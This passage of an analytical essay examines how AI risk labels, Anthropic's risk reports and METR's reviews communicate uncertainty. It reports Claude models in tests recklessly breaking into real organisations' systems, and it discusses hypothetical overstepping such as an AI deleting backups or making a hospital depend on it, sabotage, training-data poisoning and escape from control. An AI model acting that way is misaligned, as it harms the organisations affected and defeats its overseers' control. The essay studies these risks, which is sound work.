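| Shurakov, only people who had chosen to claim knowledge | 6% | 43% | 95% |

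Each of Shurakov's percentages comes from 100 people. For the last row, to address the worry that some participants never believed the claim, Shurakov first asked 450 people whether they would say "I know" or "I don't know", and dropped the 53 who chose "I don't know". The effect still appeared among the remaining participants.

The row about Peter is evidence against the interest-relative view. The speaker's stakes went up and Peter's didn't, yet 61% of people took back the claim that Peter knew, as contextualists would expect.

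Shurakov also thinks the results seriously challenge the view that stakes make no difference to knowledge. If half the participants withdraw a claim because a mistake would have serious consequences, something about the claim has clearly changed for them. But they may have been refusing to vouch for it rather than judging it false. Someone whose partner has just mentioned a disaster may say "I don't stand by it" to mean "let's go and check". It would help to run the same experiment with people who had said only "the bank will be open". If they backed down equally often, the effect would not be specific to "know".

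Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, thinks it plausible that the stakes in "some salient practical task" affect how readily people say that others know something. This might help explain the pattern, since a person judging Bob's statement in a survey has nothing to deposit, while a person imagining the phone call has to decide what to do next.

The experiments give good evidence that people want more checking when a mistake would do more harm. They don't settle whether the meaning of "know" changes too. Either way, a developer can expect that many people who accept "we know the filter works" in a small trial will probably stop accepting it before a public launch.

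### Rudner's argument

Philosophers on every side of this debate can agree that the engineer should test the filter again before the launch. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued from the same kind of caution that moral judgements are part of scientific work itself.

Rudner observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of an uncontrolled chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept before the first atomic test, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those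 terms.

Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. It is easiest to see in statistics, where a tester must choose a significance level. At the common 5% level, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. There is "nothing sacred" about such figures, according to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes.

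If a developer tests the hypothesis that Juniper gives criminals no extra help, the 5% level limits how often the test raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a real danger, which also depends on how many people take part. A small study can therefore find "no significant difference" and support release even though nobody has decided that missing a danger is the less serious mistake.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

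Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them (summarised in Henschen, 2021, *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*). On this view, Juniper's developer would report a 0.5% chance that the filter is broken, and everyone else would decide what to do about it.

This division of labour is useful partly because many people may rely on the same finding. A game studio and a hospital could both use Juniper's filter, but they have very different amounts to lose. Both can use the 0.5% figure even though no single standard of evidence suits them both.

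Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that a scientist may state a degree of confidence without accepting anything further. That seems right as a point of logic, but in practice somebody has to produce the number, and mistakes in producing it have their own harmful consequences.

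Heather Douglas developed this point in 2000, using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline samples on slides of rat liver showed tumours, and they disagreed about the same slides. Counting doubtful samples as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. Douglas concluded, in the words of *Inductive Risk*, that "the practical costs of making an error should influence the evidential standards" for scientific claims.

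Testers of AI models face the same choice. Suppose Juniper makes 200 attempts to write ransomware. Four of the programs work and eight almost work. The success rate is 2% if the tester counts only the working programs and 6% if the tester also counts the near misses. A developer that reports only "2%" has made that choice for its readers, and the choice matters to anyone worried about criminals who could fix a nearly finished program. Jeffrey's advice still helps if the developer reports both figures and describes the borderline programs, because readers can then choose for themselves.

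Isaac Levi objected instead that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. An engineer could believe the filter works and still test it again because so much depends on it. Henschen thinks Rudner's later defenders, including Douglas, have failed to refute either Jeffrey or Levi.

Even so, neither objection lets a developer avoid the value judgement. A reviewer who only estimates risks can perhaps just report a probability, but a company that releases Juniper must have treated some chance of error as small enough to go ahead. Rudner advised being precise about such judgements instead of making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

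### How small a chance of error is small enough?

A short calculation can make the judgement precise. Suppose the developer releases Juniper if it calls the model safe, and otherwise holds it back. The developer could mistakenly hold back a model that was within its risk limit, with a loss of H, or release one that was over the limit, with a loss of M. H includes lost income and whatever good the model would have done.

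| | Juniper is within the limit | Juniper is over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Say "safe" and release | 0 | M |
| Hold back | H | 0 |

Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that Juniper is over the limit. This is the chance that the developer is wrong to call the risk acceptable, which is different from the risk of a cyberattack.

The expected loss from releasing is q × M, and the expected loss from holding back is (1 − q) × H. Releasing is better only if:

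qM < (1 − q)H

Adding qH to both sides gives q(H + M) < H, and therefore:

q < H/(H + M)

So the developer should say "safe" only if q, its chance of being wrong, is below H/(H + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If H = 1 and M = 99, it is 1%. If M rises to 9,999, it falls to 0.01%.

Suppose q is 0.5%. If M is 99, releasing Juniper has an expected loss of 0.495 and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.995, so the developer should release it. If M is 9,999, the expected loss from releasing rises to about 50, while the expected loss from holding it back stays at 0.995. The developer should then hold Juniper back, even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

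The calculation leaves out the option of testing for longer. If one more month of tests would settle whether Juniper is safe, the only loss from waiting is a month's delay. If that loss is 0.01 instead of 1, and M is 99, the developer should release Juniper at once only if q is below 0.01/99.01, or about 0.01%. If q is 0.5%, it should run the tests, even though releasing Juniper would be better than withholding it for good.

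The rule is harder to apply when the possible loss is extreme. If M is a billion times H, the chance of error must be below one in a billion. Testing can't establish that, because the chance of a flaw in the tests themselves is bound to be higher. Following the rule then means holding back, unless the benefits people would miss are also enormous. Some people expect AI to bring benefits on that scale, so they could accept the rule and still want the release.

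### Why a developer and a reviewer can differ

Suppose the developer and an outside reviewer have read the same test results and agree that q, the chance that Juniper is over its limit, is 0.5%. The developer counts only its own losses. A wrongful release would cost the developer 99 times as much as needlessly holding the model back, mostly in lawsuits and lost customers, so it accepts a q of up to 1% and calls Juniper safe. The reviewer also counts what hospitals and other victims would lose, and puts the ratio at 9,999. The reviewer therefore accepts a q of only up to 0.01% and refuses to call Juniper safe.

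Both have reasoned correctly from their own figures, but the figures may not be equally good. A critic could fairly call the developer selfish for leaving out the hospitals. But a developer that counted everybody's losses could reach the same verdict. If it believed that Juniper would greatly speed up medical research, it might set H at 100 instead of 1. With M at 9,999, its limit would be 100/10,099, or again about 1%.

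The two sides disagree only when q is between 0.01% and 1%. Both would hold Juniper back if q were higher and release it if q were lower. Further tests can therefore end the argument even if neither side changes its mind about the stakes.

Suppose Juniper exceeds its limit only if the ransomware filter is broken, and a test catches 90% of broken filters and never fails a working one. If the filter passes, the chance that it is broken drops from 0.5% to about 0.05%, and the reviewer still says no. If it also passes a second test of the same quality, the chance drops to about 0.005%, and the reviewer can agree to the release. But the second test must be able to catch faults that the first one missed. If the filter fails only in Portuguese and both tests are in English, the reviewer learns nothing new from the second pass.

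## What do labels such as "low" and "very low" risk tell the reader?

The developer and the reviewer disagreed about Juniper, but both put the chance that it was over its limit at 0.5%. Real risk reports often give a label such as "low" or "very low" instead of a number. Two people can accept the same label with very different numbers in mind, and neither will notice unless one of them asks.

### "A serious possibility"

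American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, as Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His board at the CIA had issued an estimate saying that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

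Kent then asked the other board members, who had reviewed the wording together before approving it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but gave up because their evidence was too poor to support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used a scale with only five levels.

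| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 points |

Kent's scale would be little help in describing the risk of AI disasters. Its lowest step runs from 2% to 12%, and few people would call a 5% chance of a catastrophe "low", let alone "very low". The probabilities that matter in a risk report are mostly below 2%, where the scale has no steps to separate 1% from 0.01%, a hundredfold difference.

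The CIA never adopted the scale as an official glossary. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Do definitions help?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, does define its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the terms as defined by asking people to put numbers to them in sentences from an IPCC report. The readers' numbers differed significantly from the official ones, even when they could consult the definitions.

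*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the research to 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. One sentence they read said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. According to Fordham Now, a university news site, only a small minority gave a figure above 90%, and the vast majority put the probability at around 70%. In general, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

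The researchers also tried printing the numbers beside the words. This brought people's readings closer to the official meanings, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readings that were consistent with them. Doubling a small share can still leave many people wrong, but it is a large gain for a few extra characters. The result suggests that a developer would help readers more by putting the number next to the label each time it appears than by defining the label in a glossary at the back.

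Budescu worried that the public would underestimate climate change, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. With AI, the same tendency could have the opposite effect. If people also read "very unlikely" as closer to 50%, they will think a disaster is more likely than the developer meant.

The climate studies probably understate how widely people's readings of "low risk" would vary, because risk depends on severity as well as probability. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing ten million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Some readers would call that a very low risk because the probability is so small, while others would call it high because of the expected deaths.

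### What Anthropic's labels cover

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts catastrophic risks into categories and gives each one a label. These are the labels in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which centres on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model:

| Category | Label |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
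| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Neither the executive summary nor the overall assessments of sabotage and automated research give a probability for any label. Anthropic does use numbers for the size of the harm. It counts sabotage as a priority if the sabotage could, for example, raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Readers have to decide for themselves how likely such sabotage would have to be before the risk went from "very low" to "low".

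Anthropic also uses both labels for one risk. In its section on automated research, it calls the risk "very low" in the opening table and in the overall assessment, but "low for the time being" in the discussion between them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did much the same in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR concludes in the summary that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", but agrees in the detailed assessment that it is "very low".

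A risk can be both "low" and "very low", just as a very tall person is also tall. But if "low" includes "very low", a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the author would also have said "very low". Somebody comparing reports can then easily mistake a change of wording for a change in risk, or miss a real change. For example, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists, describes automated research as staying at "low" in August, although it was "very low" in the February table.

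A label can also stay the same while the risk changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Suppose that "very low" means anything under 1% a year. The risk could then rise ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without a new label, while a further rise to 1.1% would change the label.

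Several risks that are each "low" can add up to a total that isn't. METR's 2025 review covered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and METR agreed that each contributed little expected risk and that the total was therefore low. That conclusion holds only if each contribution is small enough. If "low" meant under 1%, nine independent risks of 0.9% would each be low, but the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − (0.991)^9, or about 8%.

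### Two moves from "very low" to "low"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its next risk report and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

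Yet Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", a passage the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz, the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Its central estimate of the risk may hardly have changed. Möller and Hansson, who count uncertainty as part of safety, would approve of the new label. But a reader who treats the labels as probabilities will conclude that a disaster has become more likely, when Anthropic may mainly have meant that it trusts its own reasoning less.

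Mowshowitz thinks "very low" was hard to defend even on Anthropic's own arguments. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment, which somebody causes on purpose, as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that "very low" applied only to the remaining risk, since it had set engineered misalignment aside before analysing the rest, or that "low" included "very low". A stated range for each label would show whether either reply works.

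The wording matters more in this report because Anthropic broke the misalignment risk down into factors, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains, and rated those in words too. For instance, it considered severe misalignment that shows up across many situations "very unlikely", and thought people were "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 0.1% and 70%, the chance of harm that nobody prevents is 0.1% × 30% = 0.03%. If another takes them to mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, more than eighty times as high, even though both readers followed the argument correctly.

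The second change was to an earlier rating. In section 4.6.1 of the August report, Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz mentions this while discussing misalignment, which is a different risk. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic didn't know this when it wrote the February report.

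The change from "very low" to "low" meant different things for the two risks. Anthropic had become less sure of its misalignment estimate. For weapons, it had learned that a safeguard it had counted on had been partly switched off, and that its February rating had been too favourable all along.

Mowshowitz would call the misalignment risk at least "low" and leans towards "medium". He doubts that anyone has a strict definition of the three labels, so he calls the final verdict "kind of vibey". His "medium" may reflect a higher estimate than Anthropic's, or a similar estimate and a stricter use of the word.

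### A survey that stopped at 50%

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) closely examines the evidence behind one "very low" rating. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The fear is that AI could speed up science, especially AI research, faster than people can manage. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't yet do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company.

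Automated tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 was as good as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would rule this out, and the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

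The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40%, the results would have been the same as if they had all thought it was 0.4%. METR pointed out that the risk implied by the answers could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Five of the sixteen didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and later explained that they had either been forecasting something different or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone was strongly pressured, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It worried that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in a conversation, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

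One of the five never directly gave the lower answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. A more accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer the question. METR dropped the point from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

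METR had other complaints about the survey. The introduction told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out a higher danger level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". The sample of sixteen people was small. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its earlier trials with software developers.

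Even perfect answers would have left a gap in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. The survey contained a hint of this. The same staff gave estimates of how much more productive the model made them, and the median was 100%, which means that a typical respondent reported getting twice as much done. (METR's doubts about such self-assessments apply to this figure too.)

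A catastrophe would take much more than an AI replacing a junior researcher, so even if the chance of that replacement was 40%, the chance of a resulting catastrophe could still be tiny. But Anthropic would then have to justify "very low" mainly by showing that the later steps are unlikely, and the survey didn't cover those steps.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low", but didn't think Anthropic's report had shown it. By the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of science, and METR had found in its own tests that the model's abilities were limited. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

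METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people write in any percentage. METR wasn't fully independent when it made these criticisms, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic didn't veto the review or remove anything from it.

### Should developers print numbers?

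The best argument for numbers comes from Kent's board. Its members had agreed on a phrase, but their disagreement about the danger became clear only when Kent asked them for odds. Numbers can also be added, multiplied and compared with last year's. People with different amounts to lose can each apply a reported probability to their own decisions, as Jeffrey argued about scientists' reports in general.

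Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". They also warned that many readers only want a general impression and won't notice careful wording, which Kent admitted was partly true. Kent had also abandoned the eleven steps of his own first scale because the evidence couldn't justify them, which supports the poets' side.

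There is much less evidence about AI catastrophes. Anthropic writes that the probabilities of harm from automated research "are difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. If it published a figure such as "0.3%", readers might think the number was based on measurements when it was based only on a few people's guesses.

Figures can be hard to interpret even when they come from proper statistics. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) notes that climate scientists calculate the IPCC's likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that rest on different ideas of probability. It concludes that the resulting terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method of scoring. If this is true of climate science, which has long records and tested models, an AI company that gives a percentage should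 at least say how it got the number.

These are good objections to a single exact figure, but they are weaker against a range. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance that Juniper causes a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median is 0.5% and the average is about 2.5%, so a developer that prints only one of these makes a choice its readers can't see. Printing "low" hides both that choice and the experts' disagreement. Printing all five figures doesn't overstate the experts' precision, and it shows readers that the highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest.

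A lack of consensus is therefore a poor reason to prefer a label to a number. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" must think it is below some level. If Anthropic would withdraw the label at a 5% chance, it can write "under 5%" without knowing whether the true figure is 1% or 0.001%. METR's proposed survey option is an upper limit of this kind. It wouldn't make the staff better at judging the model, and someone who ticks "<1%" may be badly wrong, but later events could at least show the error.

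Sometimes assessors don't know enough to give even an upper limit. In such cases, Kent's rule was to call the event "possible", without adding "barely" or "serious", so that readers would know to prepare for it without reading any odds into the word. Anthropic came close to this when it described the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", though Kent would probably have left out "low".

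Reviewers should also make clear what they mean by these labels. METR asked Anthropic for an option under 1% because that would be closer to "very low", but gave no figure when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To compare its findings with the companies' own reports, readers need to know whether METR and the companies use the labels in the same way.

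Printing an upper limit beside each label, as in "very low (under 1% a year)", would follow the format that worked best in the climate studies. A hospital group that could tolerate a 2% chance would then know the risk was acceptable, while one that could tolerate only 0.1% would know it needed to ask for more evidence.

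## When a developer and an outside reviewer disagree, is it about facts or about words?

Kent uncovered his board's disagreement by asking each member for odds. That worked because "a serious possibility" stands for a probability. Developers and reviewers also argue over words such as "safe" and "misalignment", which no single number can replace. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more general test for whether two people disagree about the world or only about how to describe it.

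### Banning the word

Chalmers uses an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. James's camping companions were evenly split on whether the man goes around the squirrel. James pointed out that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never passes from its front to its side to its back. Nobody had doubted either fact, so the campers were arguing only about the phrase "go around".

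Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, they stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that was part of the original dispute and that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute wasn't only verbal.

Suppose Juniper's developer calls it safe and an outside reviewer says it isn't. When they stop using the word "safe", they find they agree that the yearly risk of a cyberattack is 0.1 points higher with Juniper than with rivals' models alone, and 2.1 points higher than in a world without language models. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute was only about the word. But if the reviewer thinks the first figure should be 0.9, they disagree about a fact, and rewording won't resolve that.

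The developer and the reviewer can also keep the word "safe" and label its two meanings separately. "Safe-1" could mean that a model adds at most half a point to the risk in today's world, and "safe-2" that the risk with the model is at most half a point above the risk in a world without language models. Juniper is safe-1 but not safe-2, and both sides can sign a statement saying so.

The two sides may still disagree about whether the developer ought to release Juniper. Chalmers expects this kind of questioning to end eventually at words that can't be defined in simpler ones, and "ought" is a likely example. If both sides agree on everything a release would cause and still disagree about whether it ought to happen, more definitions won't settle the disagreement.

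The test can fail if the substitutes are no clearer than the original. A developer and a reviewer who replace "safe" with "unlikely to cause serious damage" may start arguing about "serious", and then they have to ban that word too. They may also miss a real disagreement because neither thought of the sentence that would have revealed it.

### Arguing about a word to decide what to do

Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are sometimes worth having. Whether people count something as "torture", for example, can affect whether they allow it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell give an account of such disputes in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013).

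The linguist Chris Barker observed that you usually learn something about Feynman's height from the sentence "Feynman is tall." But if Feynman is standing in front of you, you can already see his height, so you learn what the speaker counts as tall. Similarly, if a developer has already published the figure of 0.1 points and then adds "so Juniper is safe," readers learn what the developer counts as safe but nothing more about Juniper.

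Suppose two people agree on exactly what interrogators do when they waterboard a prisoner, and on how much the prisoner suffers. One follows the United Nations' definition of torture, which covers severe pain or suffering. The other follows a definition that lawyers at the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as bad as that of organ failure. By their own definitions, the first can truthfully say that waterboarding is torture, and the second that it isn't. They keep arguing because people generally think that nobody may torture prisoners, so deciding whether waterboarding counts as torture largely decides whether interrogators may do it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers use a word to argue about how people ought to use it.

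Some arguments about a word are factual disputes rather than negotiations. For example, two people who disagree about what Norwegians currently count as tall could use a survey to find out who is right.

Suppose a regulator lets hospitals buy only software that a panel has certified as "safe". Juniper's developer and the reviewer accept both figures, 0.1 and 2.1, but still disagree about whether the panel should certify it. You can check whether they are negotiating by imagining that the regulator drops the word and publishes a list of approved products instead. If they would then argue about whether Juniper belongs on the list and no longer care whether it is called "safe", the word mattered to them mainly because it determined whether hospitals could buy Juniper.

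Critics object that people in these arguments don't think they are discussing words. Herman Cappelen makes a version of this objection in *Fixing Language* (2018), arguing that people who call waterboarding torture care about what happens to prisoners rather than the word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers can be wrong about how their own conversations work, and that arguing over a word is often a way of arguing about something important. That seems fair, but they still need some other evidence that a given argument is a negotiation over a word.

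This account also does not easily explain what happens when somebody concedes. A person who comes to accept that waterboarding is torture will probably say "I was wrong", even though, on this account, their earlier statement was true by the definition they were using.

The two speakers may mean the same thing after all. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient means what doctors mean by "arthritis", so he is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. Perhaps one of the two people arguing about torture is mistaken in the same way. This objection is weaker for "misalignment", since AI researchers don't share one definition that could be used to correct everybody else's.

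Given these objections, two people who use a word differently are not necessarily negotiating how it should be used. Negotiation is a more plausible explanation when they agree on the other facts and something practical depends on the word. Three disputes from 2026 meet those conditions to different degrees.

### Two routes to "low"

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR staff members (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked the argument behind Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

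Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. As with METR's earlier review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the draft.

Replacing "low" with a number would help a little, but the more important disagreement is over sentences that don't contain "low" at all.

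Anthropic called severe, widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and expected people to prevent much of the harm. It also argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's checks unnoticed. METR could reject much of what Anthropic wrote about the models' character and the company's defences and still reach the same rating, as long as the models couldn't do enough damage.

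Some invented figures for Juniper show why the reasons matter.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Juniper is severely misaligned | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it could then cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that nobody would stop it | 10% | 50% |
| Total risk | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Total risk if the second figure rises to 50% | 0.05% | 5% |

The developer and the reviewer multiply different numbers and get the same risk estimate, so a reader who sees only that estimate will think they agree. Then the developer builds a more capable successor, and both agree that it has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. If nothing else changes, the reviewer's risk estimate is now a hundred times the developer's.

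The quotation about "ruling out misalignment" is harder to interpret because it mixes two questions. One is how likely the models are to be misaligned, given everything in Anthropic's report. The other is how small that probability must be before anyone can claim to have ruled misalignment out. Someone could accept Anthropic's "very unlikely" and still think it falls far short of ruling misalignment out, because "very unlikely" might mean 2% and ruling it out might require 0.01%.

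METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious factual complaint. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that Juniper's risk is high, and its developer uses a method that gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the method gives a "low" result only 5% of the time when the risk is high, that result reduces your estimate from 10% to about 0.6%. But if it gives a "low" result 90% of the time when the risk is high, your estimate barely falls, to about 9.5%. You could still believe that the risk is low for other reasons, such as having watched Juniper fail at difficult tasks.

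The word "low" can therefore make a developer and a reviewer seem to agree when they disagree a good deal, which is the reverse of James's squirrel. In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

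Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove" cleanly. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers "can form their own views". Two readers who had seen that evidence could at least find out whether they disagree about the probability of misalignment or about how much proof to demand. Publishing it wouldn't resolve every disagreement because, as Cotra also points out, researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to take control.

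### Do careless models count as misaligned?

Anthropic's August report defines "misalignment", which makes it easier to test for. The definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, applies to "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context", so the same model can be misaligned at one moment and not at the next. A computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. This includes secret scheming, even when the model's answer looks harmless.

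An honest mistake doesn't count, and neither does a failure from lack of ability or information. The report's scenario for high-stakes misalignment centres on a model with access to important systems deliberately doing lasting damage, so it also leaves out sloppy code. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do such damage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions within major governments. The assessment covers only models that existed in July, but it includes harm they might do by corrupting their successors.

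Mowshowitz likes the definition but thinks the scenario is too narrow, because a model could do great harm incidentally while pursuing something else. He points to a series of failures at OpenAI that led up to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the harm he saw there was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. He says this "very much was" misalignment in a high-stakes setting. He also cites the AI researcher Nate Soares, who observed that a model could carelessly launch other AI agents and so bring about a misaligned state without being misaligned by Anthropic's definition.

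It helps to separate two meanings of "misalignment." Let "misalignment-1" be Anthropic's notion, and let "misalignment-2" also include any harm a model causes incidentally. Suppose a hospital asks a model called Juniper to free up disk space, and Juniper deletes the only backup of the patient records. That harm counts as misalignment-2, whether or not it also counts as misalignment-1.

| Why Juniper deletes the backup | Misalignment-1? | Misalignment-2? |
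|---|---|---|
| Somebody had labelled it "old test data" | No | Yes |
| The label said "backup", but Juniper ignored it to finish sooner | Probably | Yes |
| Juniper wants to make the hospital depend on it | Yes | Yes |

The middle row shows that "incidental harm" differs from an "honest mistake". Juniper doesn't want to hurt the hospital, but a reasonable person would find its disregard of the label clearly objectionable. Anthropic's definition therefore covers more than the deliberate harm its scenario focuses on, and part of Mowshowitz's complaint is about the scenario rather than the definition.

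Anthropic had to judge real cases of this kind. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a criticism by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming such incidents on the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

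By September, Anthropic had judged that the models behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since a model can behave recklessly without having a bad goal, as Juniper does in the middle row. But a member of Congress who read that the incidents weren't evidence of "misaligned goals" could easily have concluded that the models had done nothing wrong. If Anthropic had avoided the word "misaligned", it would have had to tell Congress whether the models had seen signs that the systems were real, and what they did next.

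Once everyone uses the two subscripts, much of the argument over the definition disappears. Anthropic can say that the risk from misalignment-1 is low without implying anything about misalignment-2. Mowshowitz's remaining doubts about misalignment-1 concern Anthropic's evidence.

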